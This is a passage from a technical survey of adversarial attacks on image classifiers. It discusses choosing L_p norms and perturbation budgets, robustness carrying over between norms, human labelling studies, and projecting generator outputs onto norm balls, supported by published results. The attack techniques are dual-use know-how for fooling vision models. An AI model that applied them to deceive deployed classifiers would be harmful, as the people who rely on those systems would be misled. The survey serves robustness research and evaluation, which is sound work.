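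Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide a better test of the norm itself, because they ran one algorithm under both norms on six networks. On held-out images, the L_2 perturbations had higher fooling rates on VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, by 3 to 12 points, while the L_∞ perturbations had higher rates on CaffeNet (93.3% against 85.6%) and VGG-F (93.7% against 87.0%). However, the algorithm does not adapt fully to the norm, because it measures each addition by its L_2 norm under both budgets.

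A mixed result is unsurprising at these budgets. For a linear score with weights w, an attacker can raise the score by up to 10‖w‖_1 under L_∞ = 10 and by up to 2,000‖w‖_2 under L_2 = 2,000. The L_∞ budget is therefore better for the attacker when ‖w‖_1 is more than 200 times ‖w‖_2. If all the nonzero weights are equal, this requires more than 40,000 of them. Which norm looks more dangerous depends on the model and the pair of budgets, so the fooling rates do not provide a general ranking of the norms.

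### Robustness to one norm under attacks in another

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which researchers attack each training image and train the model on the result. The attack needs a norm and a budget, and the model may not be protected against attacks outside them. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 separately against L_∞, L_2 and L_1 attacks, then tested each trained model against all three. The budgets were 8/255 for L_∞, 0.5 for L_2 and 12 for L_1. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all three attacks.

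| Trained against | No attack | L_∞ | L_2 | L_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L_2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L_1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Worst of the three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |

As *S2O* (2026) points out, union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy for a single norm. It may be lower if different attacks break different images, as happened with the model trained against L_2.

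Training against L_∞ perturbations also protects well against L_2 perturbations, but hardly at all against L_1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had reported that training with one norm seemed to protect against the others too, which fits the L_2 column but not the L_1 column. The failure under L_1 was worse on ImageNet. Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained against L_∞, and its accuracy was 29.8% under L_∞ (budget 4/255), 17.7% under L_2 (budget 2) and 0.0% under L_1 (budget 255). Two transformers, a newer kind of network, did much better under L_2 (40.1% and 45.3%) but reached only about 3% under L_1.

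The dual norms may explain this. To first order, training against L_∞ attacks penalizes the L_1 norm of the gradient, whereas resisting L_1 attacks requires the gradient's largest absolute entry to be small. For example, suppose the absolute entries of two gradients each sum to 1, with everything in a single entry of the first and 1/n in each of the n entries of the second. L_∞ training penalizes both equally, because an L_∞ attack of a given size raises the loss by the same amount for either, but an L_1 attack raises it n times as much for the first.

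Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no model can resist both L_1 and L_∞ perturbations. In their example the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An L_1 perturbation of size 2 moves the sum by at most 2, which has almost no effect, but an L_∞ perturbation of 0.04 can move it by 400 and reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists this L_∞ perturbation, which is too small to flip a value of 1 to −1, but is vulnerable to the L_1 perturbation, which is large enough to do so.

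The theorem covers all classifiers for this task, including ones that combine the features. Their error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such data are much simpler than real images.

The conflict is milder on real images. In the last row of the table, the model trained on the worst of the three attacks for each image scores 2 to 3 points lower than each norm's specialist under L_∞ and L_2, and 11 points lower under L_1. Its training took up to three times as long.

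Croce and Hein also found that a short retraining can add robustness under a norm that the original training left out. They trained a large CIFAR-10 model, which had 65.6% accuracy under L_∞ attacks and 8.1% under L_1 attacks, for three more passes through the data using only L_1 and L_∞ attacks. Its L_1 accuracy rose to 58.3% and its L_2 accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.2%, while its L_∞ accuracy fell to about 54%.

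They left out L_2 attacks because, for a linear classifier, robustness to L_∞ and L_1 attacks implies some robustness to L_2 attacks. The squared L_2 norm of the weight vector w is at most ‖w‖_1 times ‖w‖_∞, so the L_2 distance to the boundary is at least the square root of the L_∞ distance times the L_1 distance. With an L_∞ budget of 8/255 and an L_1 budget of 12, this lower bound is about 0.61, above the L_2 budget of 0.5. For deep networks this is only a rule of thumb, but the L_2 robustness of their models barely changed when they varied the two budgets and kept the product fixed.

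Newer models have not closed the gap. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to one or more of several specialized networks, reports a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class part of ImageNet. The better of the two earlier methods it compares with reaches 15.9% and 37.5%. Robust CurveMoE's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images is 73.6%, so it loses almost half its accuracy when an attacker may choose the norm. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested against several norms. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from a single author using their own tool, but it also suggests that the gap remains.

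Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on MNIST against L_1, L_2 and L_∞ attacks at once, and it appeared to resist all three. But its gradients had become uninformative for the L_1 and L_2 attacks, a failure called gradient masking. When they added attacks that do not use gradients, the model's accuracy fell to 52%. Tests under a norm the model was not trained for should include at least one gradient-free attack.

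### Which norm suits which use

L_∞ is the obvious choice for comparing a model with published results. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has been the standard since Mądry and colleagues' work, and because L_∞ limits the change to each entry separately, a budget allows the same number of grey levels at any resolution. L_∞ also suits an attacker who controls the whole image file and wants no single pixel to stand out. However, a high score under L_∞ is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker who can change a few pixels heavily.

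L_2 is better when the total size of the change matters but its location does not. Rotating the coordinate axes leaves the L_2 norm unchanged, so with suitable scaling a budget on pixels is also a budget on the image's frequency components. This is not true of the other norms. Randomized smoothing, one of the main methods for proving robustness, also gives its guarantees in L_2. Its drawback is that an L_2 budget depends on resolution, and the customary budgets vary even at one resolution. *S2O* tests CIFAR-10 models at L_2 budgets of both 0.5 and 1.5, or 2.3 and 6.9 grey levels per entry if spread evenly.

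L_1 and L_0 fit changes to a small part of the image, such as a few pixels. L_0 is right if the attacker can set those pixels to anything, and L_1 if large changes should use more of the budget than small ones. Training against L_1 seems to help against both kinds of attack. In a test by Croce and Hein on CIFAR-10, a network trained against L_1 kept about 40% accuracy under an L_0 attack, while the same network trained against L_∞ kept 7%.

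Experiments with viewers are still needed to settle which norm best tracks what people notice. To judge whether a model is safe to deploy when nobody knows what the attacker will do, the tester should attack it under at least L_∞ and L_1, because robustness carries over least between these two norms. The tester should also report union accuracy beside the separate figures. A model with 48% accuracy under L_∞ and 6% under L_1 averages 27%, but an attacker who can choose the norm will reduce its accuracy to 6% or less.

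## Choosing the threshold

Once the norm is chosen, the result still depends heavily on ε. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators that fooled the classifier VGG-16 on 66.9% of images at an L_∞ budget of 7 grey levels and on 88.5% at a budget of 13. Neither figure means much without a reason to consider 7 or 13 a sensible limit. In practice, researchers mostly take ε from earlier papers.

### Where the customary budgets come from

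Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 0.1 and 0.3 as the usual L_∞ thresholds on MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They knew of no published reasons for such choices. Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect often use a larger budget of 16 grey levels, as in one of the tests in *PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

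| Budget | Used for | Change per entry if spread evenly, in grey levels | Early or typical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ = 0.3 | MNIST | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues |
| L_∞ = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues |
| L_2 = 0.5 (0 to 1 scale) | CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | Croce and Hein |
| L_∞ = 4/255 | ImageNet | 4 | Croce and Hein |
| L_∞ = 10 | universal perturbations, ImageNet | 10 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
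| L_2 = 2,000 (0 to 255 scale) | universal perturbations, ImageNet | 5.2 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| L_∞ = 16/255 | attacks on unseen models | 16 | Zhang and colleagues |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the two budgets for universal perturbations to keep the perturbation's norm far below that of the images, so that it would be "quasi-imperceptible". They supported the claim that it was quasi-imperceptible with example images, not a test with viewers. Poursaeed and colleagues then adopted both budgets. In 2025, Wu, Tan and colleagues still used the L_∞ budget of 10 in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, to match the settings of two earlier generator attacks.

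For MNIST, the closest thing to a justification is Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that a classifier distinguishing ink from no ink should tolerate an error of 0.25. Tramèr and colleagues later tested 0.3 in a labelling study and found that some perturbations of that size change which digit people see. A similar small study of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 appeared seven years after that budget came into use. Both studies asked people which class they saw, not whether they noticed the perturbation. The other three budgets in the table seem to rest on convention.

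### Four percent of a typical image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the average norm of an ImageNet validation image as about 250 for L_∞ and 50,000 for L_2. Budgets of 10 and 2,000 are therefore both 4% of a typical image's norm. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, made this ratio the budget itself:

$$\zeta_p=\frac{\|\delta\|_p}{\|x\|_p}$$

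They set ζ to 0.04 in all their experiments, on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet.

The ratio adjusts an L_2 budget for image size. A CIFAR-10 image as bright as the average ImageNet one has an L_2 norm of about 7,140. A budget of 2,000 would be 28% of that norm, while a budget of 4% again allows an even change of about 5.2 grey levels per entry. Hayes and Danezis compare results on both datasets and call ζ = 0.04 equivalent to 10 and 2,000, but the L_2 equivalence can hold only at ImageNet's size. The ratio is therefore the better choice for repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment.

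The two budgets are equal as percentages but not equally permissive, since changing every entry by 10 gives an L_2 norm nearly twice the L_2 budget. The percentage also varies from image to image because a universal perturbation has a fixed size. An L_2 norm of 2,000 is 4% of the average image's norm, but 10% for a dark image with a norm of 20,000.

The ratio is a flawed guide to visibility because it gives the largest budget to a plain white image, which has the largest possible norm but no texture to hide the noise.

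### How strength grows with the budget

A larger norm ball contains every smaller one, so the best attack available to an attacker can only get stronger as ε grows. The gain gets smaller, though. Poursaeed and colleagues measured the fooling rates of image-dependent perturbations at three L_∞ budgets:

| Classifier | ε = 7 | ε = 10 | ε = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
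| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |

Raising the budget from 7 to 10 grey levels adds 13 to 16 points to the fooling rate, and raising it from 10 to 13 adds 1 to 8. On VGG-16, the gain shrinks mostly because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The share of images on which the attack fails falls from 33.1% to 19.2% and then to 11.5%, so each increase of 3 grey levels removes about two fifths of the remaining failures. On Inception-v3, the attack fails on only 1.7% of images at a budget of 10. Comparing two strong attacks on that model would require a smaller budget, because both would score close to 100% at 10.

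The pattern is similar for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked the segmentation network FCN-8s on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They scored the untargeted attacks by mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true map assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them does, and the mean is taken over all classes. A lower value means a stronger attack. In the targeted attacks, they used the generator to try to make the network output a fixed map, and measured success as the share of pixels that matched it.

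| Attack on FCN-8s | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, universal (mean IoU) | 12.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Untargeted, image-dependent (mean IoU) | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Targeted, universal (success) | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Targeted, image-dependent (success) | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

The untargeted universal attack requires a budget of 20 to reach the 2.1% that the image-dependent attack reaches at 10. Using one perturbation for all images therefore requires about twice the budget here.

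On ImageNet classifiers, a universal perturbation needs a far larger norm than the smallest image-dependent perturbation that works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested several kinds of perturbation on the classifier CaffeNet at a range of L_2 norms. At a norm of 2,000, their universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, while random directions fooled it on only 10%. They estimate that a random perturbation needs a norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. In theory, that is roughly √n times the norm of the smallest perturbation made for the image, which would therefore be about 52, or 0.13 grey levels per entry. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that a budget of 2,000 gives an image-dependent attacker around forty times what is needed. An ε that is demanding for a universal attack can therefore be far too large to test an image-dependent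 one.

The universal perturbation does much better than a random one because the directions that fool the network on different images have a lot in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the smallest fooling perturbation for each of many images, scaled them to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, fell quickly. A random vector of norm 2,000 built from the 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, almost four times as many as an unrestricted random vector.

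### Different rates at the same budget

At an L_∞ budget of 10, Poursaeed and colleagues' universal perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images, while their image-dependent generator fooled it on 80.8%. An image-dependent generator could ignore its input and produce the universal perturbation every time, so the best image-dependent attack must do at least as well as the best universal one. The 80.8% is therefore at least 2.9 points below the highest rate possible at this budget. On VGG-19, the image-dependent attack did better, as expected, with 84.1% against 80.1% for the universal attack, but this doesn't show that either rate is close to the maximum, because a measured fooling rate is only a lower bound on what the budget allows.

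The bound can be very loose. Hayes and Danezis compared three universal attacks on ResNet-152 at the same L_∞ budget. The network's error rate on held-out images was 88.1% under their generator, 87.9% under the iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and 36.9% under a method by Mopuri and colleagues that uses no training images. These rates include the roughly 22% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Testing only the third method would have made ResNet-152 seem fairly robust at this budget.

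Hayes and Danezis claim that their generator consistently outperforms both other methods. On held-out images this is true under L_∞, but under L_2 the iterative algorithm did better on four of the six networks.

The fooling rate also depends on how many images are used to build the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of held-out images with a perturbation built from 10,000 training images, and on just over 30% with one built from 500. They also found that a perturbation built for VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on at least 53% of images, with no increase in the budget. As a defence, they trained VGG-F further on images with universal perturbations added. A newly computed perturbation then fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before. Repeating the procedure did not help further, and the fooling rate was 80.0%.

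Recent generators reach high fooling rates at the old budget, even on models that weren't used to train them. Wu and colleagues trained a generator to disturb the internal features of DINO and MAE, two vision transformers trained on unlabeled images, then tested it on twelve other ImageNet models at an L_∞ budget of 10. It fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of 1,000 images and ResNet-50 on 81.7%, but the transformer MaxViT on only 41.3%. On six models trained with adversarial examples, the rates ranged from 52.5% to 89.1%. Every other attack they compared did worse on MaxViT, and the weakest fooled it on only 5.5% of images. Because the rate depends so much on the attack, the 59% of images on which this one failed should not be read as MaxViT's robustness at this budget.

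Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to compare because they are reported by "perturbation rate", which is measured on the finished images, rather than by a limit. Their generator builds up the perturbation over several passes. Trained against Inception-v3 and tested on seven other models, it had average success rates of 55.6%, 66.5% and 72.8% at perturbation rates of 8.29, 9.27 and 9.95. In a test with ε fixed at 16, the perturbation rates were between 8.95 and 11.40, so a rate of 10 should not be read as a budget of 10.

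In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained AdvGAN, the older generator on which theirs builds, against Inception-v4. Its average success rate fell from 57.4% to 49.4% as the perturbation rate rose from 11.67 to 12.11. A larger perturbation gives the attacker more options, so a drop like this points to a problem in the attack or its training and is weak evidence about the models under attack. Readers can easily check for this warning sign in any paper.

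### Reporting every threshold

A robustness curve avoids the choice of a single ε by giving the result for all of them. Risse and colleagues define it as

$$R(\varepsilon)=P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x')\ne y\big)$$

where x is a random image, y its correct label, f the classifier and d the distance in the chosen norm. At ε = 0 the curve gives the ordinary error rate, and it can only rise from there. A lower curve means a more robust model.

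Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which replaces the correct label y with the model's own prediction f(x). The curve starts at zero and gives the fooling rate that a perfect image-dependent attacker would achieve at each ε. The three fooling rates that Poursaeed and colleagues measured on VGG-16 are lower-bound estimates of three points on this curve.

To draw a robustness curve, the tester records the norm of the smallest successful perturbation found for each test image. Attacks often miss the smallest perturbation that would succeed, so the measured curve lies on or below the true one. Risse and colleagues used PGD for L_∞ and an attack by Carlini and Wagner for L_2. They acknowledge that the search takes a lot of computation for large models and datasets.

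Their results on CIFAR-10 show why the extra work can be worthwhile. They compared small networks trained by several methods, including ordinary training, adversarial training and a method by Wong and Kolter that minimises a provable bound on the loss under attack. The table gives error rates under L_∞ attack:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
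| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Wong and Kolter | 43% | 57% | 73% |

At 1/255, adversarial training is 5 points better than the other method, but it is 11 points worse at 4/255 and 19 points worse at 8/255. If the error rates rise linearly between 1/255 and 4/255, the two methods perform equally at about 1.9/255. Correct measurements at a single threshold can therefore favor either method, depending on the threshold. Among the study's four robust training methods, adversarial training is the best at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255.

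The robustness ranking of two classifiers can in principle reverse any number of times as the threshold changes. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of thresholds with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every threshold in one set and the second is more robust at every threshold in the other. Testing at a few thresholds therefore cannot rule out a different ranking between them, although real robustness curves are unlikely to cross many times.

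A curve can also show that a model was fitted to one threshold. When Risse and colleagues tested networks trained at an L_∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, the slope of both curves changed at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond the budget on many images. Such a model would score well at 0.1 but be much less robust at slightly larger budgets.

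Few papers included such curves at the time. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 12 gave results for only one threshold, 5 for a few, and 5 for a wide range.

### Distances between classes

When curves cross, the reader still has to decide which ε matters. Risse and colleagues propose judging a threshold by how far apart the classes are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest L_∞ distance they found between two images of different classes was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a dataset of German traffic signs. They conclude that a budget of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST but impossible for traffic signs.

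The budget can be at most half the smallest distance, because beyond that point the copied labels conflict. For the traffic signs, half of 0.07 is about 9 grey levels. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would be just under this limit, but the 16/255 customarily used for attacks on unseen models would be too large for at least one pair of signs. For CIFAR-10, the limit is about 34 grey levels.

This yardstick can show that a budget is too large but not that it is small enough, because it only measures distances between images that someone has collected. On MNIST, half the smallest distance is 0.44, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit people saw with perturbations of 0.3. The smallest distance also depends on how many images one compares. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 from MNIST, and the smallest distance they found is larger than the 0.76 between a 4 and a 9 in Goodfellow's example.

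### What people see at 8/255

The photographs that Tramèr and colleagues cited as changing class all involved budgets of at least 16/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, provide evidence at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They trained a large network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with the previous best of 71.07%. They then examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the network misclassified under attack.

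Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, which suggests that the perturbation had created a recognisable object of that class. Most of the rest showed nothing clear.

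If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. A score of 74% at this budget should therefore be compared with the human score of roughly 90%, because a model that labels images as people do would also lose points on the invalid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing those images from the benchmark. On the 9,273 that remain, their network scores 79.49% and people score an estimated 96.46%.

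The estimate is rough. It comes from only three people, who all knew the purpose of the study. They were right on about 64% of the attacked images, some 25 points below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. They misread about a tenth of these tiny photographs even before the attack, so some of their errors come from hard images and not from the perturbation. On the other hand, the human figure could be too high, because nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network got right. As with the MNIST models, the network may have kept its answer on some images where people would have changed theirs.

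Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar ceiling without using human labels. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss. For training data of perfect quality it becomes

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. Converted to accuracy, it corresponds to a plateau near 90%. The agreement with the human figure is suggestive, but it relies on a very long extrapolation. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and by their estimate matching human performance would take about 10³⁰.

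Neither result rules out a model scoring above 90% at 8/255. A model could do so by keeping the original label on images that no longer show the original object, so a very high score at this budget is a reason to check the attacked images.

Whether a given ε is too large also depends on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues showing that perturbations mislead people more easily when the attacked network is robust. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that means nothing to a person. A robust network is unaffected by most such patterns, so the attacker has to use the budget on changes that people also recognise. A threshold that preserved labels for weak models may therefore stop doing so as models become more robust, and testers should repeat the check with each much more robust model.

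## Rescaling the raw output to the norm ball

A generator's last layer does not necessarily keep its raw output small, so the attacker needs a function that takes any vector r of n numbers and returns a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. Several functions do this, and they turn the same r into different perturbations. A full description of an attack must therefore specify the function as well as the norm and the threshold.

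### One factor for the whole perturbation

Radial rescaling multiplies every entry of r by the same number. In the rule of Poursaeed and colleagues, that number is never above 1:

$$\delta=\min\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|r\|_p}\right)r$$

They describe the result as having "a fixed norm", but the formula only caps the norm. With an L_2 budget of 2,000, a raw output of norm 5,000 comes out at 2,000, while one of norm 600 stays at 600. To fix the norm, one has to drop the minimum:

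$$\delta=\frac{\epsilon}{\|r\|_p}\,r$$

This version scales the output of norm 600 up to 2,000. Weng and colleagues use it in their algorithm for optimising a universal perturbation directly, and call it "norm projection". The name is inaccurate, because a projection leaves a vector already inside the ball unchanged. The rescaling is also unstable near zero. At a budget of 10, the almost identical raw outputs (0.001, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.001, 0, 0, 0) become (10, 0, 0, 0) and (−10, 0, 0, 0).

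The two formulas agree whenever the norm of the raw output exceeds the budget, which happens easily on large images. A 224 × 224 colour output exceeds an L_2 budget of 2,000 grey levels once the root-mean-square size of its entries passes about 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale. A reimplementation based on the words "fixed norm" will therefore usually produce the same perturbations as one based on the formula, except when the generator's output is very faint.

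For L_∞, Poursaeed and colleagues describe constraining the output's "maximum value" in the same paper, a riskier phrase because the norm is the largest *absolute* value. Code that takes the phrase literally would find a maximum of 3 in (3, −40, 1, 0) and leave the vector unchanged at a budget of 10, although the magnitude of −40 is four times the budget.

### A limit on each entry

An attacker can also enforce an L_∞ budget entry by entry. Clipping, which PGD also uses, does this directly:

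$$\delta_i=\max(-\epsilon,\ \min(\epsilon,\ r_i))$$

A smooth alternative uses the tanh function, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. It is close to a straight line of slope 1 near zero and flattens out for large inputs. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, in *NAG*, train a generator that turns 10 random numbers into a universal perturbation. They put a tanh after its last layer and multiply by the budget, which is 10 grey levels:

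$$\delta_i=\epsilon\tanh(r_i)$$

Every entry then lies between −10 and 10, whatever the generator outputs. No finite input reaches the limit, but a raw value of 1.83 gives 9.5, which rounds to 10. If the raw output is in grey levels, ε · tanh(r_i/ε) is the more natural form, because it leaves small entries nearly unchanged. A generator can learn to work with either form, since the weights of its last layer can scale to account for the factor of ε.

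Some generators output a whole image instead of a perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues considered that design and preferred to generate the difference, which gave them better control over its size. Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, generate the image and regain control by pulling it back around the original:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big)$$

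Here G(x) is the generated image. The minimum and maximum bring each entry to within ε of the original, and the outer clip keeps it in the valid pixel range. Apart from the outer clip, this is the same as clipping the difference r = G(x) − x. At a budget of 10, if the original entry is 120, a generated value of 144 becomes 130, while 114 stays at 114. Naseer and colleagues also speak of "a fixed norm", although an image already within the budget does not change. Nakka and Salzmann bound their generated images the same way in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*.

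Generating an image instead of a perturbation makes it harder to leave budget unused. A perturbation generator can leave the photograph unchanged by outputting zeros, but an image generator would have to copy the photograph closely. If it instead gave each entry one of the 256 grey levels at random, about 93% of the entries would be at least 10 levels away from an original value of 128, and clipping would set their change to exactly 10 or −10. Even if the generator returns the same picture every time, the perturbation varies with the photograph because the clip depends on G(x) − x.

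### Which of these functions are projections

For L_2, radial rescaling with the cap gives exactly the projection, the point of the norm ball nearest to r. If ‖r‖_2 ≤ ε, both leave r where it is. Otherwise, take any z in the ball. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|r-z\|_2\ \ge\ \|r\|_2-\|z\|_2\ \ge\ \|r\|_2-\epsilon$$

The rescaled vector εr/‖r‖_2 is at distance ‖r‖_2 − ε from r, so no point of the ball is closer to r. It is the only point of the ball at that distance, because both inequalities become equalities only if z has the direction of r and length ε.

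Projecting r onto the L_∞ ball clips each entry to the interval [−ε, ε]. The projection is the point z in the ball that minimises the squared distance Σ(r_i − z_i)². Each z_i can take any value in the interval regardless of the other entries, so each term can be minimised separately. The minimiser is the point of the interval nearest to r_i, which is the clipped value.

The L_1 ball requires a little more work, since its limit applies to the sum of the absolute entries. Suppose that sum is over the budget and has to fall by some total amount. The squared distance is the sum of the squared cuts, and for a given total this is smallest when all the cuts are equal. An entry can't usefully be cut past zero, however. The best solution is therefore to reduce every absolute entry by the same λ and set to zero those smaller than λ, an operation called soft-thresholding:

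$$\delta_i=\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,\max(|r_i|-\lambda,\ 0)$$

Here λ is the value that makes the L_1 norm exactly ε. *Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* (2007) proves this as a lemma. Mishkin's *Solving Projection Problems using Lagrangian Duality* derives the projections for all three norms by one method.

*Contextual Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2023) gives a procedure for finding λ that extends one by Duchi and colleagues. It sorts the absolute entries from largest to smallest as u_1, u_2 and so on, then computes (u_1 + … + u_k − ε)/k for each k. λ is this value at the largest k for which u_k is above it. For r = (24, −6, 3, 0) and an L_1 budget of 20, the values for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 5 and 4.33. The third entry, 3, is below 4.33, so k is 2, λ is 5 and the projection is (19, −1, 0, 0). The projection is 7.7 from r, while radial rescaling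 gives (14.5, −3.6, 1.8, 0), which is 9.8 away. The sorting takes on the order of n log n operations, according to *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020). This is little computation compared with a pass through a large network.

*KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (2021) proves that soft-thresholding r by λ gives the same result as clipping r at λ and subtracting the clipped vector from r. In the example, clipping (24, −6, 3, 0) at 5 gives (5, −5, 3, 0), and subtracting that leaves (19, −1, 0, 0). Projection onto the L_1 ball therefore keeps the peaks that clipping would cut off. Under an L_0 budget of k entries, the projection keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, as *Linear Inverse Problems with Norm and Sparsity Constraints* (2015) explains.

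Other values of p usually have no such shortcut. Won, Lange and Xu (2022), in *A unified analysis of convex and non-convex lp-ball projection problems*, note that practical algorithms were largely limited to p = 0, 1, 2 and ∞, and propose iterative algorithms for the rest.

Attack software does not always use the projection, even under L_1. The function clip_eta in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* clips under L_∞ but multiplies by min(1, ε/norm) under both L_2 and L_1. The L_1 constraint in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.constraints* uses the Euclidean projection. For the vector and budget above, clip_eta would return (14.5, −3.6, 1.8, 0) and SecML-Torch would return (19, −1, 0, 0). *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, posted on GitHub, proposes a change to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used attack library. The attacks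 would work for any p of 1 or more, but the default projection is labeled "suboptimal" because an optimal one would need a slower iterative method.

### One vector through each function

The table applies the functions to r = (24, −6, 3, 0) at an L_∞ budget of 10 grey levels. The raw vector has an L_2 norm of 24.9. The last column gives r·δ, the gain on a linear score whose weights equal r.

| Function | Perturbation | L_2 norm | Angle to r | Distance from r | Gain |
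|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial, capped or exact | (10, −2.5, 1.25, 0) | 10.4 | 0° | 14.5 | 259 |
| Clipping | (10, −6, 3, 0) | 12.0 | 18.2° | 14.0 | 285 |
| 10 · tanh(r/10) | (9.84, −5.37, 2.91, 0) | 11.6 | 16.2° | 14.2 | 277 |
| 10 · tanh(r) | (10.0, −10.0, 9.95, 0) | 17.3 | 40.1° | 16.1 | 330 |

If a generated image differs from the original by r, pulling it back to the norm ball gives the result in the clipping row. The capped and exact versions of radial rescaling give the same result for r because it exceeds the budget. For r/10, which is inside the ball, capped rescaling and clipping would return (2.4, −0.6, 0.3, 0) unchanged, while exact rescaling would return (10, −2.5, 1.25, 0), the same result as for r.

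Radial rescaling keeps the direction of r, while clipping turns it by 18 degrees. This turn can help the attack, because the best L_∞ attack on a linear score is the sign pattern, here (10, −10, 10, 0), with a gain of 330. Clipping moves the vector part of the way towards that pattern, and applying tanh directly to r moves it almost all the way.

Clipping leaves every entry at least as large in absolute value as radial rescaling does. If the largest absolute entry M of r exceeds ε, radial rescaling turns |r_i| into |r_i|ε/M. This is at most |r_i| because ε/M < 1, and at most ε because |r_i| ≤ M. Clipping gives the smaller of |r_i| and ε, which is therefore at least as large. On a linear score, clipping gains at least as much as radial rescaling when every entry of r has the same sign as its weight. If some entries have the wrong sign, clipping also keeps those at least as large, so they lower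 the score by at least as much.

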